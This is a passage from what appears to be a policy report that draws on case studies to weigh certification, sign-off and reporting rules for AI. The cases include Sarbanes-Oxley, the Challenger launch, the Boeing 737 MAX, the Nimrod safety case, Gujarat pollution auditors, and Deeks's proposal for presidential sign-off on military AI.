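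Compliance has been poor. The Government Accountability Office's *International Commitments* (2026) reviews the 311 agreements that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials had concluded it. Where the law required publication, the department met the deadline about 53 per cent of the time.

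The legal reasons the State Department gave Congress also varied in quality. Before concluding a binding agreement, an agency must explain the legal basis to the department and get its approval. The department generally cited particular laws or treaties for these agreements. Non-binding agreements do not require its approval, and it justified them to Congress with one stock paragraph about the president's constitutional powers. Review before a decision may therefore produce better reasons than a report afterwards, but it does not guarantee them, since the approval procedure already existed when the department was sending Congress the memos with implausible citations.

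GAO also found that the department had not created a channel for staff to report breaches, although the law requires one. The department did not ask agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything, and it resisted a recommendation to start. Hollis, who once worked in its treaty office, thinks the incentives to report are weak because officials build careers by negotiating agreements and get no credit for reporting them. He believes compliance has worsened since March 2025.

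The Lawfare Institute, which publishes on national security law, sued the State Department in March 2026, alleging that the government had failed to post at least nine major agreements, including deals with Costa Rica and Panama to accept deported migrants. On 31 August a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, in an opinion reprinted in LAW.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026). At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the department broke the law.

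The ruling does show one advantage of a duty to publish. The judge accepted that withholding information the law makes public can injure a publisher enough for it to sue, whereas people who object to a false certificate on foreign aid usually can't sue. But if the publisher won, the agreements would become public without being cancelled.

Congress has occasionally added a financial penalty. For fiscal years 1988–89 and 2005–07, it denied funds to carry out agreements that the department had not reported. Nixon points out that the money became available again as soon as the department sent the agreement, which weakened the incentive to report on time. She proposes automatically restricting spending on any agreement reported late until Congress votes to lift the restriction.

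### British ministerial directions

In Britain, a civil servant can make a minister take written responsibility for a questionable spending decision. The most senior official in each department, the permanent secretary, is its "accounting officer" and answers directly to Parliament for its spending. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes four tests for a proposal. Two of them, regularity and propriety, concern whether spending stays within what Parliament has authorised. The other two, value for money and feasibility, concern whether it is likely to be effective.

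If a minister wants to continue with spending that fails any test, the official must ask for a written instruction, called a ministerial direction. The official then carries out the decision, and the minister is responsible for it. Since 2011, it has been presumed that directions will be published, according to the government's collection of *Ministerial Directions*. When one must stay confidential, the official sends it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees with an explanation, according to a Treasury answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

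A direction reverses the usual order of a certificate, because the expert declines to vouch for the decision and the minister can go ahead only by signing. Kenneth Adelman also objected in writing to Reagan's certificates on Pakistan, but his memos were secret and Reagan did not have to overrule him publicly. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a direction follows "a long period of vigorous argument" and protects the official when a parliamentary committee asks questions. That protection gives officials a personal reason to object when they might otherwise stay quiet.

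A duty to put a decision in writing doesn't stop a determined minister. In June 2015 ministers directed the Cabinet Office to give £3 million to Kids Company, a children's charity, despite the permanent secretary's concerns about value for money. The government published the direction 17 days later, and the charity closed in August. The exchange left a clear record of who had taken the risk, but it did not save the money.

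The Institute for Government counted 55 directions from 1990 to 2015, 43 of them solely about value for money. Ministers issued fewer than three a year on average in the decade before 2020. The Institute counted 19 in 2020, during the pandemic.

These figures count only the times ministers overruled their officials, so they omit cases where a minister dropped a plan because officials objected. The Institute says that ministers who receive a warning will normally pursue another option. If so, most of the deterrence happens in the omitted cases. If officials object to 20 plans and ministers abandon 18 of them, the count is two, the same as if officials had objected to only two plans and been overruled on both. A low count might also mean that officials are afraid to object.

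The government did not count all objections. In 1999 the prime minister told Parliament that there was no central record of formal dissent unless it led to a direction (Hansard, 1999, the official record of debates). He added that until December 1994 departments did not have to tell the Treasury about directions on value for money. Hansard (2000) lists eight directions for 1990–94 and 18 from 1995 to July 2000, but this trend is unreliable because part of the increase may reflect the new reporting rule.

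The 2020 jump is also weak evidence that ministers had stopped fearing publicity, because they were spending quickly in an emergency and officials had little time to establish value for money. But the jump did affect scrutiny. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* reports the Institute's finding that each direction attracted less parliamentary attention than in earlier years, so publicity may restrain ministers partly because directions are rare.

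### A presidential signature for military AI

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, proposes adapting the covert-action law to AI used by military and intelligence agencies. Her proposal covers tools that could start a war or use force autonomously, tools that lead directly to decisions to detain people, and tools whose discovery could seriously damage foreign relations. To authorise the use of such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination". The determination would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that its use was lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk.

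The president would have to notify congressional committees soon after signing and keep them informed about significant failures and changes. If these duties took too much of his time, Deeks would let Cabinet-level officials sign for their own agencies. She expects the requirement to prompt agencies to review each other's drafts, as government lawyers have done with covert-action findings.

Deeks prefers procedural rules to bans on particular tools because she thinks legislators are more likely to agree on procedure. In Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025), *The Double Black Box*, a podcast about her book, she gives the example of facial recognition used against a foreign group that some Americans consider terrorists and others consider freedom fighters. People who disagree about building the tool may still agree that officials should act lawfully and answer for their choices. According to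 Handrinos (2026), *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, a report of a later lecture, she also doubts that countries could enforce an agreement to give up certain military uses of AI.

This is a good argument about what Congress might pass, but a procedural requirement leaves the decision with the person who wants to act. A president could sign a determination for an autonomous weapon that a ban would have prohibited. The history of covert action suggests that the signature would at least make clear who was responsible. It gives less reason to expect that notifying Congress would prevent a dangerous use. Congress stopped the Angola operation by cutting off its funding, and could do nothing about arms sales it had not heard of.

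Deeks's proposal is also weaker than the covert-action law on timing. That law normally requires notice before an operation begins, whereas she asks for notice shortly after the president signs. An autonomous system could start a conflict before the notice arrives. Congress could fix this by requiring notice a set number of days before first use, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

Defining which AI tools need a determination would be difficult. The 1991 law exempts "traditional military activities", which gives officials a reason to classify an operation as military. An agency could similarly describe an AI tool as too minor to need a determination. Agencies may also update a tool often and use it thousands of times, so a signature on one version could be poor evidence about the next. The duty to report significant changes would help only if agencies were candid about which changes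 were significant.

Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that such oversight might reveal secret uses of AI without explaining why a system chose a particular target. Deeks agreed that it probably could not explain this directly. But she argued that officials who expected to be asked would have a reason to demand systems that could give some explanation, and that Congress could withhold money until a system became accurate enough. She also conceded that Congress might choose not to act if China seemed to be pulling ahead.

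### When a report is enough

A report can substitute for a certification requirement if someone with the power to respond reads it while the action can still be stopped or reversed. The State Department's 311 agreements over 18 months amount to about four a week, too many for a few busy lawyers to examine closely. Shorter lists of important agreements, or public memos that outside experts could check, would make it more likely that someone noticed a problem.

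A law that requires a report can also give the recipient power to respond. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 or 90 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. In principle, Congress can therefore end the deployment by doing nothing. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya beyond 60 days by arguing that it did not amount to "hostilities", so even an automatic limit depends on who interprets it.

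How early a report must arrive depends on whether the action can be reversed. Legislators who learn late of a programme that needs annual funding can still cut it off, but they cannot recall missiles already delivered. Nixon suggests wider use of "report-and-wait" rules, under which an agreement cannot take effect until Congress has had it for a specified period. If an AI statute required reports, one that arrived a day after release could be soon enough for a hosted model, but not for open weights, which cannot be recalled.

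## Sign-off by company executives and engineers

The heads of American public companies can go to prison for signing a false certificate. The presidents who vouched for Pakistan never faced that risk. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, whose chief executives denied knowing about them. Engineers who certify that a rocket or an aircraft is ready to fly seldom face prison. They usually know more of the facts than their managers do, but they may have to sign while their employer and its customer are waiting for a launch.

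### What the officers sign

Section 302 of the Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report the company files. They certify that they have read the report, that it contains no important falsehood as far as they know, and that its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. They must have evaluated those controls recently and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

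The words "as far as they know" could let an officer benefit from ignorance, but the duty to evaluate the controls limits this. An officer who never asked how the company records its sales would struggle to claim that she had evaluated the controls.

Section 906 requires a second certificate, which carries criminal penalties. According to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*, the officers state, among other things, that the report "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's financial condition and results. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If she does so "willfully", the maximum rises to $5 million and twenty years. The statute does not explain how an officer could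 knowingly certify such a report without doing so willfully. Some proposed AI laws would similarly require developers to sign their certificates under penalty of perjury.

The Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out soon after the Act passed that section 906 did not appear to punish officers who filed no certificate at all. The Justice Department closed much of this gap in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2003), which took the view that prosecutors could use the general penalties of securities law against executives who wilfully failed to file one. However, the company keeps trading without the certificate, so an officer's refusal to sign only warns investors. A refusal under the invented AI rule would stop the release.

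Under Section 304 of the Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling its shares, even if they took no part in the misconduct and did not know about it. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the government had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. This rule gives officers a reason to look for problems, as does a fine for any false certificate.

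The chief executive of a large company cannot personally check thousands of accounting entries, so many companies ask division heads to certify their own figures, and those managers may ask their staff to do the same. The Act does not require these lower-level certificates. They can reveal problems, since a regional finance manager who has to sign for a doubtful sale may prefer to report it. They also help the chief executive if the accounts turn out to be false, because she can show that her subordinates certified the figures.

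### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. He was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley, and CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reports that observers had considered the case against him among the strongest of its time. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, and five former chief financial officers testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Prosecutors also played secret recordings of his conversations. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on every count.

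Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had planned the fraud to enrich themselves and then blamed him (American Medical News, 2005). His signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false. The witnesses who could say so had admitted to fraud and hoped for lighter sentences. Certificates are supposed to produce evidence from subordinates, and prosecutors had that evidence here, but the jury did not trust it.

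The verdict is a limited test of the certificate itself. Legal analysts told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that the Sarbanes-Oxley charge was one of 36 and not central to the prosecution. Scrushy fared worse in civil cases, which have a lower standard of proof. He settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's fraud claims for $81 million in 2007, and in 2009 a court found him liable for $2.88 billion, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009). His lawyers said he did not have the money to pay the judgment.

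Weston Smith, a former finance chief of HealthSouth, pleaded guilty in 2003 to several charges, including certifying a false report. Prosecutors have convicted few chief executives of false certification since then. This could be because the certificates deter fraud. It could also be because prosecutors with enough evidence to prove that an executive knew a report was false can usually charge ordinary securities fraud as well, so they have little need for the certificate.

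### What investors made of the certificates

On 27 June 2002, before the Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures under oath by 14 August. The order gave economists a chance to measure the value of certification. If investors thought a signature made the figures more trustworthy, a company's shares should have risen when its officers signed and fallen if they missed the deadline.

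In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no unusual change in share prices around the date of signing for companies that certified, or just after the deadline for companies that did not. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that investors "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) studied the same order and reached the opposite conclusion. Shares in companies whose officers certified rose slightly more on average than market movements would predict, which the paper attributes to greater trust in the accounts. Among 42 bank holding companies covered by the order, the gain on the day of certification was between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent, and came mostly from banks that certified before the deadline. Banks with assets that outsiders found hard to value tended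 to gain more. This pattern makes sense if investors learned something from early signatures because they were partly voluntary, but could no longer use signatures to distinguish between banks once the deadline arrived and almost all had signed.

These studies measure what investors learned, not whether the officers behaved better. Even if the order had frightened every chief executive into correcting her accounts, prices might have barely moved on the day she signed if investors had expected the corrections since hearing about the order. The studies also leave out the later years of reports, which officers prepared knowing they would have to certify them.

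*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) comes closer to measuring behaviour. It finds that, among companies that could choose whether to include a certificate, those that did were less likely to manipulate their accounts to inflate earnings. It suggests that the compulsory certificates of section 302 may therefore make other companies more credible. This does not follow, because honest companies have less to fear from signing and may have been more willing to volunteer. Requiring a dishonest company to sign need not change how it keeps its books.

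### Does signing make people more honest?

Signing a certificate could also make people more honest by reminding them that honesty matters just before they are tempted to lie. For several years the best-known evidence for this was a 2012 paper in *PNAS* by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. They reported that people told the truth more often if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom.

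In their first experiment, 101 people solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. The paper reported that 37 per cent of those who signed at the top of the form exaggerated their scores, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom. In the largest study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top seemed to admit to driving about 10 per cent more, which could raise their premiums. Governments began to redesign forms because of these results.

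*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies, with 5,794 people in total, that failed to reproduce the effect. All five researchers behind the original paper helped write up the results. One study repeated the original paper's first experiment with 1,235 people, enough to detect a much smaller effect than the original one, and found no sign that the signature's position mattered. The team also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had reported very different mileages before the experiment started, and published the data.

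In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated that data. The numbers of miles driven were spread evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, as if a random number generator had produced them. Thousands of customers had apparently written down their mileage by hand without rounding it. Ariely, the only author who had dealt with the insurer, agreed that the data was fraudulent but said the company had collected and entered it, according to *A scandal in Tedhemia* (2021). *PNAS* retracted the paper that September, as Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted* reported.

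Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2023) later raised doubts about the first experiment in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*. They found signs in the experiment's spreadsheet that someone had moved participants from one group to another by hand, and that the suspicious rows strongly favoured the published result. They wrote that Gino alone had handled the data. Parker, Song and Yuan (2023) report in *Battling in Court and on Campus, HBS Professor Francesca Gino* that she denies the allegations of fraud.

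Kristal and colleagues stress that their results on whether to sign at the top or bottom of a form do not settle whether signing helps at all. There are many small experiments on that question, but they are hard to trust. In *Collective Honesty?*, for example, two out of 20 people who signed at the top of a form exaggerated their scores, compared with nine out of 23 who did not sign. The result could have disappeared if two or three people had behaved differently.

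Better evidence comes from *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, an experiment by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money online and reported their income for a 35 per cent tax, which they could evade without being caught. Before reporting, most agreed to one of 21 honesty statements. Ten statements raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven made no clear difference.

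The wording explained much of the variation. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) describes the most effective statement as a promise to be honest when reporting the income from that particular task. General claims such as "I am an honest person" did not help. The same may apply to safety certificates, since a statement about a named test leaves less room for excuses than one about responsible development. But the participants were deciding alone about small sums. A chief executive signs a text her lawyers have revised, may stand to gain millions, and has colleagues who will be disappointed if she refuses. The experiment therefore supports using specific language in certificates, but it is weak evidence that signing one would make an executive much more honest.

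### The night before Challenger

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets in sections. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections to keep hot gas from escaping. NASA classed the rings as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and they had come back damaged from several flights.

NASA already had each contractor certify in writing that its part was ready, and managers at three higher levels reviewed and endorsed the certificates in turn. On 9 January 1986, Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, signed the certificate for the boosters on Challenger's last flight. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, neither his certificate nor any other paper in the chain of reviews mentioned the O-ring problem.

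On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the Florida launch site would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. The coldest previous flight had taken off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past some of them. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

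In a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested a delay. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, told his superior Stanley Reinartz afterwards that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and should warn Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Reinartz decided not to warn Aldrich.

The main conference began at 8:45 p.m. and connected Thiokol's plant in Utah with two NASA centres. The engineers presented their charts, and their vice-president, Robert Lund, concluded that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked Kilminster for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

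George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy disputed Thiokol's reading of the data and complained that the company was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, which might force NASA to wait until April. His technical objection had some basis, because hot gas had also blown past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the danger. NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

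At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, but they took half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the photographs and sketches again until they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present then made the decision among themselves. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching at any point.

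When the conference resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the reasons for launching. He said that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive, that the main seal could survive three times the worst damage so far, and that if the main seal failed, a second ring would hold. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it at 11:45 p.m.

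Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued against the launch while his colleagues in Utah conferred. He told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had flown outside the conditions for which the motor was qualified. By his account, they expected him to sign the recommendation and he refused, so the signed recommendation had to come from Utah. Mulloy told the commission that he knew of no such request, and that it would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all the readiness documents. McDonald's opposition is well established, but it did not stop the launch. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

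The signature did harm, because it helped keep the objections of nearly every engineer in the dispute from reaching senior NASA officials. At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz showed the fax to William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had wanted to wait for warmer weather. He testified that he did not pass this on because a document signed by Kilminster indicated that the cold would not matter. The launch director, the head of the shuttle programme at headquarters and Aldrich all said they had never heard about the objections.

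The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to please a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers broke no rules, and that over several years both organisations had come to treat damage to the O-rings as normal. On her account, each safe flight made it easier to sign the next certificate.

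### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has found that the design meets safety standards. The FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part itself, so the law lets it delegate some of the work. Under an older system, it appointed individual engineers, who reported to it directly. Rules adopted in 2005 let it authorise a company, which selects its own employees to make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing received this authority in 2009. Its delegated engineers acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions.

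The 737 MAX was an old design updated with larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down but relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

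Boeing first designed MCAS to operate only at high speed and to move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but important certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

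Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Scrushy had also claimed that others kept him ignorant, in his case the people below him, and in a large organisation such a claim can be credible from someone in almost any position.

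In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. Engineers usually assumed in safety analyses that a pilot would react within four seconds. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

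Congress tightened the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Companies must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. Before it delegates findings on critical features, it must check assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also penalises managers who interfere with these employees, and bars the FAA from rewarding its own staff for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

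Congress kept delegation, and it remains part of American aircraft certification in 2026. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years. It had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of this work to Boeing, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA can now check whether its inspectors find more faults in their weeks than Boeing reports in its own.

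### A safety case for an aircraft everyone trusted

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a pipe carrying very hot air near a fuel tank. The pipe had been there for decades, and the people who had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case were supposed to find dangers like this one.

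Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they ended up documenting a conclusion they already held.

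The assumption shaped individual judgements. The analysts treated a fuel leak near the hot pipe as improbable, although the fleet's records showed dozens of leaks a year. BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that the company had not made this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, a technology company the Ministry's team had hired as an independent adviser, endorsed the work without properly reading the reports.

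Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. That is uncertain, since a careful analyst might also have trusted the long record. But the actual safety case did make things worse in one respect, because anyone who worried about an ageing aircraft could now be told that experts had examined it. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would start by looking for what could go wrong, and he wanted them to be short enough for the people who operate the equipment to read.

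### Refusing to sign

Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company could have stopped the flight by maintaining that objection. McDonald could not stop it by refusing to sign, because NASA would accept a signature from someone else at Thiokol. If any officer may sign, an organisation can look for one who is willing. A legislature could instead require the signature of whoever holds a particular post, and require the company to send any refusal to the person who makes the final decision. Under such a rule, Thiokol would have had to send McDonald's reasons for opposing the launch to Lucas along with any fax from Kilminster.

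Engineers who can refuse may still fear the consequences, and few can count on the attention of a presidential commission if their careers suffer. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that McDonald told the Rogers Commission about the conference. Thiokol then took away much of his responsibility, but restored him after members of Congress protested, and he went on to lead the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly, who had less public support, left the company and said that colleagues had shunned him.

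Boeing's delegated engineers worked under similar pressure. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by the House committee, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The 2020 Act extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated engineers had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and the order of layoffs. A manager can use either to punish an engineer without mentioning the engineer's refusal to sign off, so a ban on retaliation will not prevent all of it unless someone outside the manager's control sets the engineer's pay.

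The outcome may also depend on who has the burden of proof. A readiness review normally required the contractor to show that its rocket was safe to fly. Lund told the commission that on the night of 27 January "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the change until days later. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who felt that the engineers had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". The evidence was inconclusive, so the engineers would have won under the usual rule, but they lost under the one that NASA's managers had in effect adopted. An AI certificate worded "we found no evidence of danger" likewise puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts the model.

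Putting the burden of proof on those who want to act has drawbacks. An engineer can nearly always name an untested condition, and a rule against flying outside past experience would have prevented many safe flights. Mulloy also had some reason to object to a temperature limit introduced the night before a launch. NASA and Thiokol could have agreed on a limit in 1985, when they were already testing the seals and no countdown was running. Launching in colder weather would then have required someone to sign a waiver. Even this might not have saved Challenger. After a flight damaged an O-ring in 1985, NASA had placed a formal restriction on later launches. Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights, and the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know it existed.

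## Independent certifiers: who pays them and what deadlines do

Boeing's delegated engineers relied on Boeing for their pay, and Boeing wanted its aircraft certified. An outside certifier doesn't report to the company it certifies, but it may need that company as a customer, which gives it a financial reason to approve. A government agency doesn't need customers, but its officials may want to avoid blame, meet a deadline or help the industry they regulate, and any of these motives can affect what they approve.

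### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay a certifier comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required highly polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons and measures and reports the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and let the regulator disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports.

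The prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, which was too little for the auditor to have taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to the new system in 2009, and the rest stayed on the old one.

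Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

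Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants on the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that fell in the same narrow band | 19% | 14% |
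| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, and the repeat readings would have done so too if plants had been doing the minimum the law required. They did not, so the auditors had evidently made up many of their numbers, choosing ones that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

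The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants where it had better incentives. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants on the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit did not clearly rise. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times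 the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

### What the trial can credit

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some might have done nothing alone. An auditor with higher pay and no repeat visits could have kept the extra money without auditing any better. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking.

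The evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the surprise visits, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants on the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed that season could explain the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at their plants on the old system when those plants had recently received a surprise visit, which suggests that the visits mattered too. Higher income alone is unlikely to explain the more accurate reporting, because firms that earned it at some plants kept misreporting at others.

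This trial provides no evidence for a law that adopts only the central pool and still lets companies choose their certifiers. The results also cover only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people who checked them. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform brought benefits of $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. In 2013 they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

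### Why a regulator may refuse too often

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it can't go to another agency if it dislikes the decision. FDA officials gain nothing from the drug's sales, but they can still make the mistake of approving a dangerous drug, or of refusing or delaying a good one. People mostly blame them for approving dangerous drugs.

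In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe, because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to have caused severe malformations in thousands of babies abroad. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, but she would have become notorious if she had approved the drug.

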